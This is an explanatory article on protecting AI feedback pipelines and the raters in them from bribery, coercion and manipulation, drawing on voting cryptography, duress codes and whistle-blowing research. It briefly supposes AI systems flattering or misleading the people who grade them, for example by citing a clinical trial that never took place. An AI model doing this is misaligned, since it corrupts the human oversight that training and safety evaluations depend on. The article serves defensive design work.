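# Protecting human feedback pipelines against coercion and pressure on raters

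## How human feedback is collected and where pressure can enter

AI companies depend on raters, people they pay or appoint to compare, score, label or approve AI outputs. Each recorded judgment, such as "answer A is better than answer B", is called a label. Developers use labels to train models and to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The main training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses many labels to produce a numerical score for answers, then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

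Because raters' labels are used to train or approve models, anyone who wants a model to behave differently can try to influence the raters. An outsider can bribe or threaten a rater. An employer can push raters towards the labels it wants, and an AI system's own answers can flatter or mislead the person who grades them. The feedback pipeline runs from recruiting raters, through collecting and combining their labels, to training or approving a model. Protecting it means ensuring that the labels reflect what the raters think.

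### One label, from screen to model

Developers disclose little about this chain. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 paper on disagreement among annotators, reports that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped describing who their raters were or how they trained them. The fullest public account of a recent pipeline is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which documents how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons. Press reports describe some of what the leading AI companies do.

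Developers usually recruit raters through a vendor. NVIDIA used two, Scale AI and Translated, which together supplied over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Mercor, another vendor, interviews applicants with an AI system and advertises pay from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). Josh Dzieza of The Verge followed one Mercor recruit, a writer identified by the pseudonym Katya, in a report that 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor required her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning.

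The buyer and the vendor then agree on guidelines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. For *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) saw such guides for contractors who work on ChatGPT. The contractors pick a task from a dashboard, read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers.

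NVIDIA's raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They explained their choice in 10 to 50 words and could also mark both answers as invalid. Three to five people rated each pair independently.

Developers also check raters' work during collection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 technical guide, recommends mixing in test items with an agreed correct label and flagging raters who miss too many. Companies also pay contractors to check other contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a guide that tells these reviewers not to reveal why they suspect someone of using AI, since doing so would make AI use easier to hide. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has no true label, so developers can test raters only on items where the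 answer is fairly clear.

The next step, aggregation, combines several labels into one. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. They threw out the item if those three differed by more than two points. This rule gives some protection against bribery. If four raters choose −2 and a bribed fifth chooses +3, the rule drops the bribed label. With only three raters, the same bribe gets the item thrown out but cannot reverse the result. The team also removed every item that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer, so someone could keep a model from learning from a certain kind of example by pressuring only one rater per comparison.

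The surviving labels train the reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict which outputs raters prefer. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Lambert sets out the usual link between scores and labels, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability of preferring y depends only on the gap between the two scores, which the logistic function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

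Suppose y scores 2 and y′ scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of raters will choose y. If someone controls a fifth of the raters and makes them always choose y′, support for y falls to 0.8 × 0.73, or about 58%. y still scores higher, but the gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 1 to 0.34. Closing the gap completely would require controlling about 32% of the raters, or a smaller share if honest raters were already almost evenly split.

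In the last stage, the developer trains the policy, the model that will talk to users, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores huge numbers of answers that no person reads, so a bias it learned from a few thousand labels given under pressure can spread to prompts that no rater saw. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the labels just as much.

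### Judgments with fewer people behind them

Comparisons are the most common human judgments in AI development, but some other kinds are probably easier to corrupt. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, crowd workers also carry out safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In a safety evaluation, a rater decides whether an output is harmful. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, and a grader decides whether they succeeded. Anthropic uses expert red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks in its risk assessment. One named officer makes the final determination on how the model's capabilities affect the company's published risk analysis.

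Averaging offers little help there, since a handful of experts may do the grading and one person decides. It also offers little help when a person approves an AI agent's work, such as a change to a company's software or a payment, because a single approval takes effect immediately. Rubric writing also gives individuals a lot of influence. Katya and several hundred colleagues on her first project wrote detailed criteria for an ideal answer. A developer can apply one such rubric to any number of outputs, so anyone who influences its author also influences all the resulting grades.

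### Pressure and honest error

Pressure is any influence meant to move a label away from the rater's own judgment under the agreed guidelines. For example, a user asks whether a herbal supplement is safe with blood thinners. Answer A warns of a dangerous interaction, answer B recommends the supplement, and the guidelines plainly favour A. If a friend at the supplement company begs the rater to choose B as a favour, the friend is applying pressure.

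Bribery offers the rater a benefit, as when the company pays her $100 for each choice of B. Coercion threatens or inflicts harm, as when a caller threatens to publish her home address unless she picks B. Manipulation changes what the rater believes, feels or notices. For example, answer B might cite a clinical trial that never took place, and the rater might prefer B because she believes the citation. Her label then matches her judgment at that moment, so it should be compared with the judgment she would have reached without the deception. She also has nothing to report, which weakens any protection that relies on raters to report pressure.

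In an honest error, nobody is trying to influence the label. For example, a tired rater misses the warning in A and picks B because it is longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and standards that drift over time among the common sources of error in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) add in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a label may reflect the rater's own state, such as stress, as well as the answers.

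Labels that lean in one direction are weak evidence of pressure by themselves, because honest errors may also lean rather than scatter. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently raters answered in two existing datasets and found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters also interpret the criteria differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

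Some deliberately bad labels don't come from pressure. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, though no one had asked them to.

### When an instruction becomes pressure

Employers routinely tell raters what to prefer, and usually they should. The line between a guideline and pressure is hard to draw and depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under evidence, raters supply independent information about facts or about what a community believes. Under authority, a random or representative group of raters has standing to decide how the system should behave.

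Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters by how closely they agreed with those preferences. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. Designers who disagree with a rater can overrule her under extension, but they have reason to defer to her under the other two roles.

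Coyne writes about pipeline design and does not discuss coercion, but the same roles apply to it. The first two columns below follow his examples, and the last two apply them to employers.

| Role | Question for the rater | Legitimate instruction | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | "Prefer the neutral tone" | A vendor's manager secretly tells raters to ignore the developer's guidelines |
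| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | "Check a medical reference first" | "Mark our model's dosage as correct" |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs? | "Answer as most people where you live would" | "Never mark lyrics as offensive" |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | "Choose the behaviour you think right" | Removing raters who choose the option the developer dislikes |

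If feedback is treated as an extension of the developer's preferences, the developer can hardly pressure raters by stating those preferences, because they are the standard. A vendor or supervisor still can, by steering raters away from them. If feedback is treated as evidence, an employer may set the question and the method but not the finding. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a list that the vendor Surge AI gave to people working on Claude, which permitted more than 120 sites and banned over 50, including The New York Times and Stanford University. The outlet guesses that the ban was due to copyright concerns. Such a list is an ordinary guideline when it governs what material may enter a product, but it would cut workers off from evidence if they were checking whether an answer was true.

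The worst case is a developer that gives raters orders, treating them as an extension of itself, and then presents their judgments as independent evidence. Coyne calls such a mismatch misattribution and warns that it can shift responsibility for harm away from designers who kept control. The clearest example is a published safety evaluation. Readers assume the raters judged independently, so quietly telling raters to be lenient corrupts the evaluation, even if the employer was entitled to direct the same people's work on tone.

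### Three sources of pressure and what each can see

A briber wants to know whether the rater gave the label they paid for, and a threat works better when the person making it can check whether the rater complied. The risk of pressure therefore depends a good deal on how much of an individual label each party can see.

Outsiders, such as criminals, competitors or governments, normally can't see a rater's work unless the rater shows them. They may not know who is rating which model, since raters like Katya do not know themselves. But the work is often remote, and nothing in the ordinary setup stops a rater from photographing the screen or letting someone watch. Published data could also show outsiders how a rater judged. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends releasing individual labels so that researchers can study disagreement. If the release also included raters' written reasons,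 a briber could ask a rater to include an agreed phrase, then search for it later to find that rater's label.

Employers and vendors can see nearly everything raters do. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes platforms with automated logging and individual error reports for raters. These help with quality control, but they let an employer find unwelcome labels and punish the raters who gave them. Vendors also control pay and access to further work. In discussing an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) mentions an anonymous "speak up" hotline at Scale AI, but staff on the vendor's own labour platform, Remotasks, review workers' concerns. Employers may influence raters without intending to, and raters may not notice. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's raters gave stronger verdicts than Translated's and suggested that Scale AI might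 have trained them to, though easier prompts in Translated's share could also explain the difference.

The AI system being judged usually receives no individual labels during collection, only the combined effect of many labels through training. But it writes the text that raters read, and developers prefer to collect comparisons on the current model's own answers. It can learn more in longer conversations. Lambert notes that when raters judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, so the choice becomes part of the model's input. An agent that asks a person for approval receives the person's decision directly.

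### Six views and three questions

Six views compete on how to protect raters. Several of them come from other fields and reach AI feedback by analogy.

- Voting cryptography suggests that no rater should be able to prove to anyone how she rated, so that a briber has nothing to buy.
- The duress-alarm view would give raters a hidden way to signal, during apparently normal work, that someone is threatening them.
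- People who run insider-threat programs would treat raters as trusted insiders, with vetting, support and monitoring.
- Statisticians would make sure that no single label decides the result, either by combining many raters or by having independent auditors re-check a sample.
- The labour-protection view holds that raters need secure work and protection from retaliation, because the employer is the likeliest source of pressure.
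- Advocates of automation would hand the judging to AI models, which have no families to threaten and no rent to pay.

Researchers disagree on three questions. The first is who applies the pressure, since hiding ratings from outsiders does little to protect raters from an employer who runs the rating platform. The second is whether AI systems can themselves pressure the people who judge them, in which case raters may need protection from the text they are rating. The third is whether ratings can be both secret and accountable, since the logs that let an auditor catch a careless or corrupt rater also let a coercer check whether a rater obeyed.

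## The view that no one should be able to prove how they rated

If no one can check how a rater rated, she can take a bribe and still rate as she likes, and a coercer can't tell whether she obeyed, so he doesn't know whether to punish her. For this reason, cryptographers who design voting systems conclude that a person should be unable to prove how she voted, even if she wants to. If secrecy were optional, a coercer would order her to prove how she voted.

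A voter who uses a polling booth alone can tell others how she voted but can't prove it. Online voting removes the booth. In a simple online election, each voter encrypts her choice, signs it with a personal key and posts it on a public page. A group of servers then shuffles and decrypts the votes so that nobody can match names to choices. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes two easy ways for a coercer to get around this protection. He can give the voter a ready-made encrypted ballot and check that it appears on the page, or he can demand her key and test it against public records.

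No published system appears to apply this branch of cryptography to AI feedback. The researchers cited below write about elections, and every application of their work to raters here is by analogy.

### From receipts to orders

Benaloh and Tuinstra introduced the first version of the goal, called receipt-freeness, in 1994. A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove to anyone how she voted. This was hard to achieve. Other researchers later showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's own scheme was not receipt-free, and the cryptographer Okamoto found that his first attempt wasn't either.

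Juels and colleagues argue that even a receipt-free system leaves voters open to coercion. A coercer can order a voter to fill in her ballot at random, which cancels her influence without anyone learning her choice. The coercer can also order her to stay away and then check the list of people who voted, or take her key and vote in her place.

The same orders would work on raters. Suppose a safety team asks raters whether a model's answer is dangerous, and someone wants the answer to pass. That person could tell the strictest raters to label at random, skip the item or hand over their logins, and wouldn't need to see any labels to do so.

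Coercion resistance is the stronger property that also rules out these attacks. A coercer may give the voter any order, including "give me your password", and still cannot tell whether she obeyed. The voter therefore needs a convincing way to pretend she did.

### The protocol with fake credentials

Juels and colleagues separate the voter's identity from her ballot. Each voter has a secret credential, and she can invent a fake one that looks just as valid to a coercer.

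1. **Registration.** A registrar checks that the voter is eligible and sends her a random secret, σ, by a route that nobody can intercept, such as a meeting in person.
2. **The encrypted roll.** The registrar publishes an encrypted copy of σ next to her name. Several talliers share the decryption key, and a majority must cooperate to use it.
3. **The ballot.** The voter posts her encrypted choice and, separately encrypted, her credential. She attaches proofs that she knows what is inside and that her choice is on the list of candidates. She posts through an anonymous channel, so nothing connects the ballot to her.
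4. **The fake credential.** If a coercer demands σ, she makes up another random value and hands that over. The coercer can vote with it or watch her do so. When she is alone, she votes with the real σ.
5. **Duplicates.** The talliers compare the encrypted credentials on all ballots and keep at most one ballot per credential.
6. **Mixing.** A chain of servers shuffles the ballots and re-encrypts them, which changes how each one looks but not what it contains. The servers do the same to the roll.
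7. **The equivalence test.** The talliers compare each ballot's credential with the entries on the shuffled roll. The test reveals whether two encrypted values match and nothing else about them.
8. **Silent discard.** The talliers drop every ballot whose credential matches no entry. They decrypt the choices on the rest and publish the totals.

The talliers mix the ballots before testing credentials because otherwise the coercer could watch the ballot cast with the fake credential fail. After mixing, the coercer learns how many ballots failed but not which ones. If only one ballot failed, the coercer could still tell that the voter had used a fake credential, so the authorities or other voters need to add some invalid ballots as cover.

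The guarantee depends on the registrar being honest and not leaking credentials, and on most talliers being honest. The voter needs an anonymous channel, since a coercer who can see who voted can enforce an order to abstain. She also needs some time unobserved, so Juels and colleagues assume that the coercer works remotely and doesn't continuously watch her or monitor her computer.

The protocol is also slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of voters. With a million ballots and a million names, the duplicate check needs about 500 billion comparisons and the roll check up to a trillion. A version for AI feedback would need fewer, because it would compare only labels on the same item. NVIDIA's dataset had up to five labels on each of about 40,000 items, from a pool of about 6,400 raters. Checking five labels against the whole pool takes 32,000 comparisons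 per item, or about 1.3 billion in all.

The design also had a leak that went unnoticed for years. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang, in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?* (2022), found that step 5 reveals how many times voters have voted again. In their extreme example, supporters of candidate A vote once and supporters of B always change their minds and vote twice. The number of repeat votes should then equal the number of honest votes for B. If a coerced voter secretly casts one ballot for B, the two numbers differ by one, which exposes her. Real voters are less regular, but any link between repeat voting and choice gives the coercer some information. In the repaired version, the talliers work out each ballot's validity while it is still encrypted and reveal only how many ballots were invalid. Cortier and colleagues blame the oversight partly on too weak a formal definition of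 coercion resistance.

### Measuring how well a voter can hide

A more general definition comes from Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, in *A game-based definition of coercion resistance and its applications* (2012). It requires an evasion strategy, a course of action that a voter can follow instead of obeying. In the protocol above, she hands over a fake credential and votes later with the real one. The strategy must meet two conditions:

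- The voter almost always achieves her own goal, such as having her real vote counted.
- The coercer can distinguish evasion from obedience only to a limited degree, δ.

One can read δ as a cap on the difference between two probabilities:

P(coercer concludes "she obeyed", if she obeyed) − P(coercer concludes "she obeyed", if she evaded) ≤ δ

If δ is 0, the coercer might as well guess. If δ is 1, the coercer may always be able to tell.

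Even a perfect system usually can't reduce δ to 0, because the result itself reveals information. Juels and colleagues imagine a voter who wants to vote Democrat in a district where everyone else votes Republican. If one Democratic vote appears, no cryptography can hide whose it is. The lowest possible δ depends on the number of other voters, the number of options and how predictable people are. An election with thousands of voters hides individual votes well, but an AI comparison may have only three labels.

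### Voting again, and the last minute

Re-voting is easier for voters than fake credentials, which require them to store a secret and lie about it. The voter does as the coercer says, then votes again in private, and only her last ballot counts. Estonia uses this method for its online elections. It fails if the coercer stays with her until voting closes or keeps her identity card until then.

Giustolisi, Garjan and Schuermann tried to close that gap in *Thwarting last minute voter coercion* (2024) with a system called Loki. A trusted server keeps a public, encrypted record of each voter's ballots, mixed with dummy ballots that the server adds. The voter needs no password, but she must remember which positions in the record hold ballots she cast freely. When she votes freely again, she includes the correct list of positions. If she is coerced, she gives a wrong list, and the server ignores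 that ballot. After every ballot, the server adds a re-encrypted copy of her last free one, so a free choice always comes last.

But voting histories are easy to guess. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) describes an attack in which the coercer submits a ballot for each plausible list until one works. A record of two ballots allows only four possible lists. With voters modelled on Estonia's 2021 local election, in which about 95% of online voters voted just once, a coercer with time to submit three ballots would succeed at least 80% of the time. A successful attack also locks the voter out, because the server's record no longer matches the history she remembers.

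Qiao and colleagues then prove that no redesign can avoid the problem if the voter and the authorities share no secret in advance and her private moment may come at any time during the election. The server then has no way to tell the voter from the coercer. If a later ballot can easily override an earlier one, the coercer waits and votes last. If it can't, the coercer votes first and the voter cannot undo it. The proof covers systems that count the last valid ballot and judge each voter's signals separately, which the team believes includes all known coercion-resistant designs. Their repaired version of Loki goes back to random credentials issued at registration.

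For AI feedback, a "change my rating" button therefore helps only a rater whose coercer leaves before the deadline. If the coercer might stay until then, the rater and the platform must have agreed on a secret before the coercion began.

### Making credentials in a booth

A shared secret is hard to deliver securely. If the registrar gives a voter a credential without proof, she can't tell whether it is real, and a corrupt registrar could keep the real one. If the registrar adds an ordinary proof, the voter could pass it to a coercer. In *TRIP*, Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) solve this with paper, envelopes and a privacy booth. TRIP is the registration stage of their online voting system, Votegral.

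To make a real credential, the voter first scans a check-in ticket, and the kiosk prints a code and a symbol. She picks an envelope with the same symbol from a pile and scans the random code on it. The kiosk then prints the rest of the receipt. To make a fake credential, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk prints the whole receipt at once. She marks each credential with a pen to tell them apart.

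The difference in order works because of a type of proof that convinces only someone who watched it happen. In the simplest example, a prover wants to show that she knows a secret number x behind a public value h = gˣ, without revealing x:

1. The prover picks a random number r and commits to a = gʳ.
2. The checker picks a random challenge e.
3. The prover replies with z = r + e·x, and anyone can check that gᶻ = a·hᵉ.

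A prover who learns e in advance can cheat. She picks any z first and then computes a = gᶻ/hᵉ, which passes the same check even though she doesn't know x. The finished numbers look as valid as those from an honest proof. In TRIP, the kiosk is the prover and the envelope supplies the challenge. The voter knows which credential is real because she saw the kiosk print its commitment before she chose the envelope, but the printout doesn't record that order.

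A coercer can demand every credential a voter made, but the voter can always make one more than she admits to. Voters who face no coercion can check that their credentials are real without trusting the registrar, but coerced voters have to trust it not to help the coercer. The design also assumes that nobody records what happens in the booth.

Votegral avoids the 2005 protocol's quadratic growth in computation. In tests with simulated elections, Merino and colleagues found that it could tally a million votes in about 25 hours. They estimate that Civitas, an earlier system based on the 2005 protocol, would need 1,768 years. Creating one real and one fake credential took less than 20 seconds of machine time, even on slow hardware.

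### Whether ordinary people can use fake credentials

*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, tested the booth procedure on 150 people recruited in a Boston park. The researchers showed 120 of them how fake credentials work and gave the other 30 only real ones. Everyone then registered at a table in the park, which the researchers asked them to imagine was a government office, and cast a mock vote.

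Of the 120, 96% understood what fake credentials were for, and 53% said they would make them in a real election, which is encouraging for such an unfamiliar idea. Of the 150 participants, 39 said that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion, most often from a family member. Re-voting works badly against a relative at home, who can easily stay with the voter until voting closes.

Mistakes were common, though. Of the 92 people who made a fake credential, nine failed to vote with their real one. One had thrown it away, and the researchers couldn't establish what went wrong for the other eight, who had marked their credentials clearly. Of all 150 participants, 83% completed the whole process correctly without help.

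For some participants, the researchers rigged the kiosk to issue only fake credentials. Of those given no specific warning, 10% reported the problem to staff, compared with 47% of those whose training video had explained the trick. Even the lower rate could protect a large election, since a kiosk that gave 50 voters only fake credentials would have less than a 1% chance of going unreported. A project with a dozen expert raters would have less protection, since the chance would be about 28%.

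The study couldn't test how well people lie to someone who frightens them, which is the hardest part. No participant faced a real threat, and the session lasted about half an hour, whereas a rater might have to remember which credential is which for months. Discarding labels silently deceives a coercer, but it would also deceive a rater who picked the wrong credential by accident. She could work for weeks without knowing that none of her labels counted.

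### Carrying the protocol over to labels

A labelling version could work much like the election. Each rater would collect a real credential and some fake ones when she joined. For each item, she would encrypt and submit both a label and a credential. If someone forced her to approve an answer, she would use a fake credential, then rate the item again in private with the real one. Servers run by separate organisations would shuffle the labels, drop those submitted with fake credentials and release the result. Some designers would add a panic password, which also raises a silent alarm.

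Several ordinary features of rating work would undo this protection. Unlike an election, which asks everyone the same question, a platform assigns each item to a few raters and usually knows who they are. The rater also needs to be able to return to the item later, and she can't if the project closes without warning. If a platform pays only for labels that count, the payslip shows which credential was real, so the platform would have to pay for discarded labels too. Feedback about accuracy could also give her away, so protecting her can conflict with quality control.

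Detailed answers can also serve as receipts. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in candidates because a coercer could tell a voter to write in a random string and then look for it in the results. A rater's written reasons carry the same risk, and plain scores can too. Nine items on a seven-point scale can be scored in about 40 million ways. A coercer could dictate the scores for nine unimportant items and demand a favorable score on a tenth. If the developer later published each rater's scores under a code number, the coercer could find the pattern and check the tenth score.

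Fake credentials offer little protection against the company that runs the platform. They depend on the coercer being unable to watch raters continuously, but vendors such as Mercor install monitoring software on raters' computers. A company that also issued the credentials and counted the labels could tell which credentials were fake.

### What a small count gives away

Suppose the cryptography works perfectly, and the coercer sees only how many raters approved each item. The coercer orders one rater to approve an answer she would otherwise reject. Each of the other raters approves independently with probability 0.2.

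Let n be the total number of raters and K the number of approvals from the others. K follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n − 1, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ

The published count is K if she defies the order and K + 1 if she obeys. The coercer does best by suspecting defiance whenever the count is more likely under K than under K + 1. The coercer's advantage is the chance of suspecting her when she defied minus the chance of suspecting her when she obeyed. Adding up the differences cancels every term except the largest value of P(K = k), which is therefore the coercer's best advantage. No system that publishes the count can have a lower δ.

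With three raters, the most likely outcome is that neither of the other two approves, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the coerced rater defies the order to approve, there is therefore a 64% chance that the count of approvals is zero. The coercer then knows for certain that she disobeyed, because her approval would have made the count at least one.

The last column covers the case where the developer publishes only the majority verdict. The coercer's advantage is then the probability that the other raters split evenly, so that the coerced rater's label decides the result.

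| Raters in all | Coercer sees the count | Coercer sees only the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 21 | 0.22 | 0.002 |

Each additional rater helps only a little if the number of approvals is public. With 21 raters, the coercer's best rule is to suspect a rater of defiance when there are four or fewer approvals. Using that rule, the coercer catches 63% of defiant raters but also wrongly suspects 41% of obedient ones, which makes it a poor basis for paying bribes or carrying out threats. Hiding the number of approvals helps much more, although the coercer can still learn something whenever one label might change the verdict.

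Repeating an order helps the coercer. With five raters, each act of defiance has a 41% chance of producing a count of zero. If the coercer gives the same order on ten items and the rater defies all ten, the chance of at least one zero rises to 99.5%. With 21 raters, the coercer can reach an advantage of about 0.62 by adding up the ten counts.

Developers can instead publish totals over large batches. If those ten labels appear only as part of a single total for 10,000 items with five raters each, the coercer's advantage falls to about 0.04. The total must cover many labels from other people, because pooling only the ten items in question would hide very little.

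To protect raters in this way, a developer would have to hide individual labels, scores grouped by rater, written reasons and the count for each item. It would also have to hide which labels it discarded, including any trace of this in pay or feedback. The verdict on a single item is safe to release only when many people rated the item and the result wasn't close. None of this can protect someone who approves a model or a payment alone, because the verdict is her label and the coercer's advantage is 1.

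## The view that raters need a hidden way to report pressure

Keeping ratings secret does not end the threat. A rater who fools her coercer once may get another order, and nobody who could help her knows about it. Supporters of hidden alarms argue that protection begins when someone else learns of the threat. That person can hold back a release, set aside the rater's labels, call the police and check whether the same coercer has approached her colleagues.

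A fake credential only makes the coerced label worthless, while a duress signal, or hidden alarm, also lets the rater call for help. The signal is harder to keep hidden because someone has to act on it, and the coercer may notice.

### Panic passwords

The best-known duress signal is a panic password, which appears to log the user in as usual but warns the server that someone is forcing her. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), set out when such passwords work. The server can react secretly, for example by raising a silent alarm or discarding a vote. It can also respond in a way the coercer might see, such as lowering the limit on a cash withdrawal. Their coercer has four advantages:

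- He knows how the scheme works, though not the user's passwords.
- He can watch what she types, or make her reveal a password and type it himself.
- He can make her log in several times with different passwords.
- He can make her write down all her passwords, then choose among them at random.

In the simplest scheme, which Clark and Hengartner call 2P, the user has one normal password and one panic password. Home alarms often work this way. Suppose a burglar forces an office worker to switch off the alarm. A single use of the panic password brings the police, so he gains nothing by making her enter both passwords.

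But 2P fails if the server only discards what the user does under threat. A coercer who wants one valid vote can make the user vote twice, with a different password each time, and one of the votes will count even though he doesn't know which.

The burglar can raise his chance of avoiding the alarm to 50% by making the worker write down both her normal password and her panic password, then picking one at random. With four panic passwords and one normal one, his chance would fall to 20%, but she would have to remember five passwords.

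Clark and Hengartner compare 2P with several alternatives:

| Scheme | How the user signals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2P | She enters a second password | The coercer can demand both passwords |
| 2P-lock | She enters a second password, and using both within a set time locks the account | The coercer can wait for the lock to end |
| P-Compliment | She enters anything except her real password | Every typing mistake sends a signal |
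| 5-Dictionary | Her password is five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words send a signal | Some typing mistakes still produce real words |
| 5-Click | She clicks a different permitted object, such as another face, in at least one of five pictures | She must remember which objects count |

2P-lock suits a robbery at a cash machine, where the robber can't wait. The account locks no matter which password the victim enters first, so the lock doesn't reveal whether that password was the real one. This fails if the victim had logged in normally shortly before the robbery, because any password that then locks the account must be the panic password.

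Raters are more likely to face a coercer who can wait, such as a relative or a manager. Against such a coercer, Clark and Hengartner favour schemes with a practically endless supply of panic passwords. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10²² five-word passwords, so a coercer can never be sure he has exhausted the false ones. The two expected most typing mistakes to produce non-words, which the server would reject as ordinary errors, but they didn't test this with users.

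If the user can reset her password online, a coercer can get around all these schemes by forcing her to hand over whatever the reset requires. Where the stakes are high, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to setting and resetting passwords in a place free of coercion.

### Duress codes in practice

There is little public evidence on how well duress codes work, and Clark and Hengartner point out that some of the relevant research may be classified. The fullest review concerns cash machines. In 2009 the US Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to study codes and buttons that would let a customer under threat call the police. The agency's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN.

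The best-known proposal was the reverse PIN. A customer whose PIN was 1234 would enter 4321, and the cash machine would pay out while alerting the police. PINs such as 2222 read the same backwards, so they would need a separate rule. Joseph Zingher patented a version in 1998 and spent years trying to sell it to banks. Banks in Kansas declined his offer of a free trial. Many people still believe the feature exists, and PolitiFact (2019) was correcting the rumour nine years after the FTC's report. The manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf told 10TV that it had never installed such codes and knew of no other maker that had.

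The banks worried most that a frightened customer would forget or fumble the code, and that the robber would think she was stalling and hurt her. The FTC found no evidence for or against this because nobody had tried the system. Zingher compared the objection in Police Magazine to saving no one because the technology can't save everyone.

Help might also come too late, since a robber can leave with the cash in a minute. In 2006 US data cited by the FTC, police reached about 26% of reported robberies within five minutes, and another 39% took six to ten minutes. Delay matters less for AI feedback, because a developer can remove a coerced label days later if it hasn't yet trained a model on that label.

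False alarms would be a serious problem for raters too. In the early 1990s, the bank Wells Fargo put visible alarm buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the local police's request. The machines produced 500 alarms, all false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons within six months. The manufacturer later made the button work only after a customer inserted a card, and told the FTC that this greatly reduced false alarms.

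Hidden codes avoid accidental button presses, but people can still enter them by mistake. The FTC quotes a warning that home alarm users easily confuse the duress code with the ordinary one. A user who does so thinks she has switched the alarm off, while armed officers may be on their way.

Even a very low error rate can produce more false alarms than genuine ones, because real threats are rare. The FTC cites an old estimate of one crime per 3.5 million cash machine transactions. If customers entered an emergency code by mistake once in a million transactions, and every victim used it correctly, there would be 3.5 false alarms for each genuine one. A rating platform with 1,000 raters who each log in 250 times a year would get 25 false alarms a year if raters entered the code by mistake once in 10,000 logins. The platform could respond to each with a phone call, but it could not send the police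 every time.

A visible response can put the user in more danger. The maker of the cash machine button advised customers to press it only after the robber had left. Bandie's *pam_panic*, a Linux login tool, destroys a disk's encryption keys when the user enters a panic password. The coercer can't get the data back, but he may work out what happened while she is still with him.

The FTC drew no definitive conclusion about whether emergency codes reduce crime, and its evidence doesn't support one. The evidence does give designers reason to plan for many mistakes and to make the first response to a signal harmless if the signal is false.

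### Reports that don't give away their author

A rater who can't send a signal during the threat may be able to report it later, when she is alone. But the coercer may still be able to tell from what happens next that she reported it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows why keeping the report confidential isn't enough.

The model has an official who may be corrupt, a witness who knows whether he is, and an authority that can investigate him. The official can't read the witness's message, but he can see whether an investigation follows. If the authority investigates only after a complaint, an investigation proves that the witness complained. The official then loses almost nothing by threatening severe retaliation, because the threat keeps the witness silent and the official never has to carry it out.

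The authority must therefore sometimes investigate when the witness has reported nothing wrong. The official then can't tell from an investigation whether she complained. To keep his threat credible, he has to retaliate after every investigation, including those that began at random, which makes the threat harder to sustain.

Let σ₁ be the probability of an investigation after a complaint and σ₀ the probability after a message that all is well. The ratio λ = σ₁/σ₀ measures how strongly an investigation suggests that the witness complained. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use as an illustration, a corrupt official finds it worthwhile to silence the witness once λ exceeds about 9.7. The best policy under these payoffs is to investigate half of all complaints and about 5% of officials with no complaint against them. Leaving some complaints uninvestigated lets the authority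 keep λ low without investigating so many honest officials.

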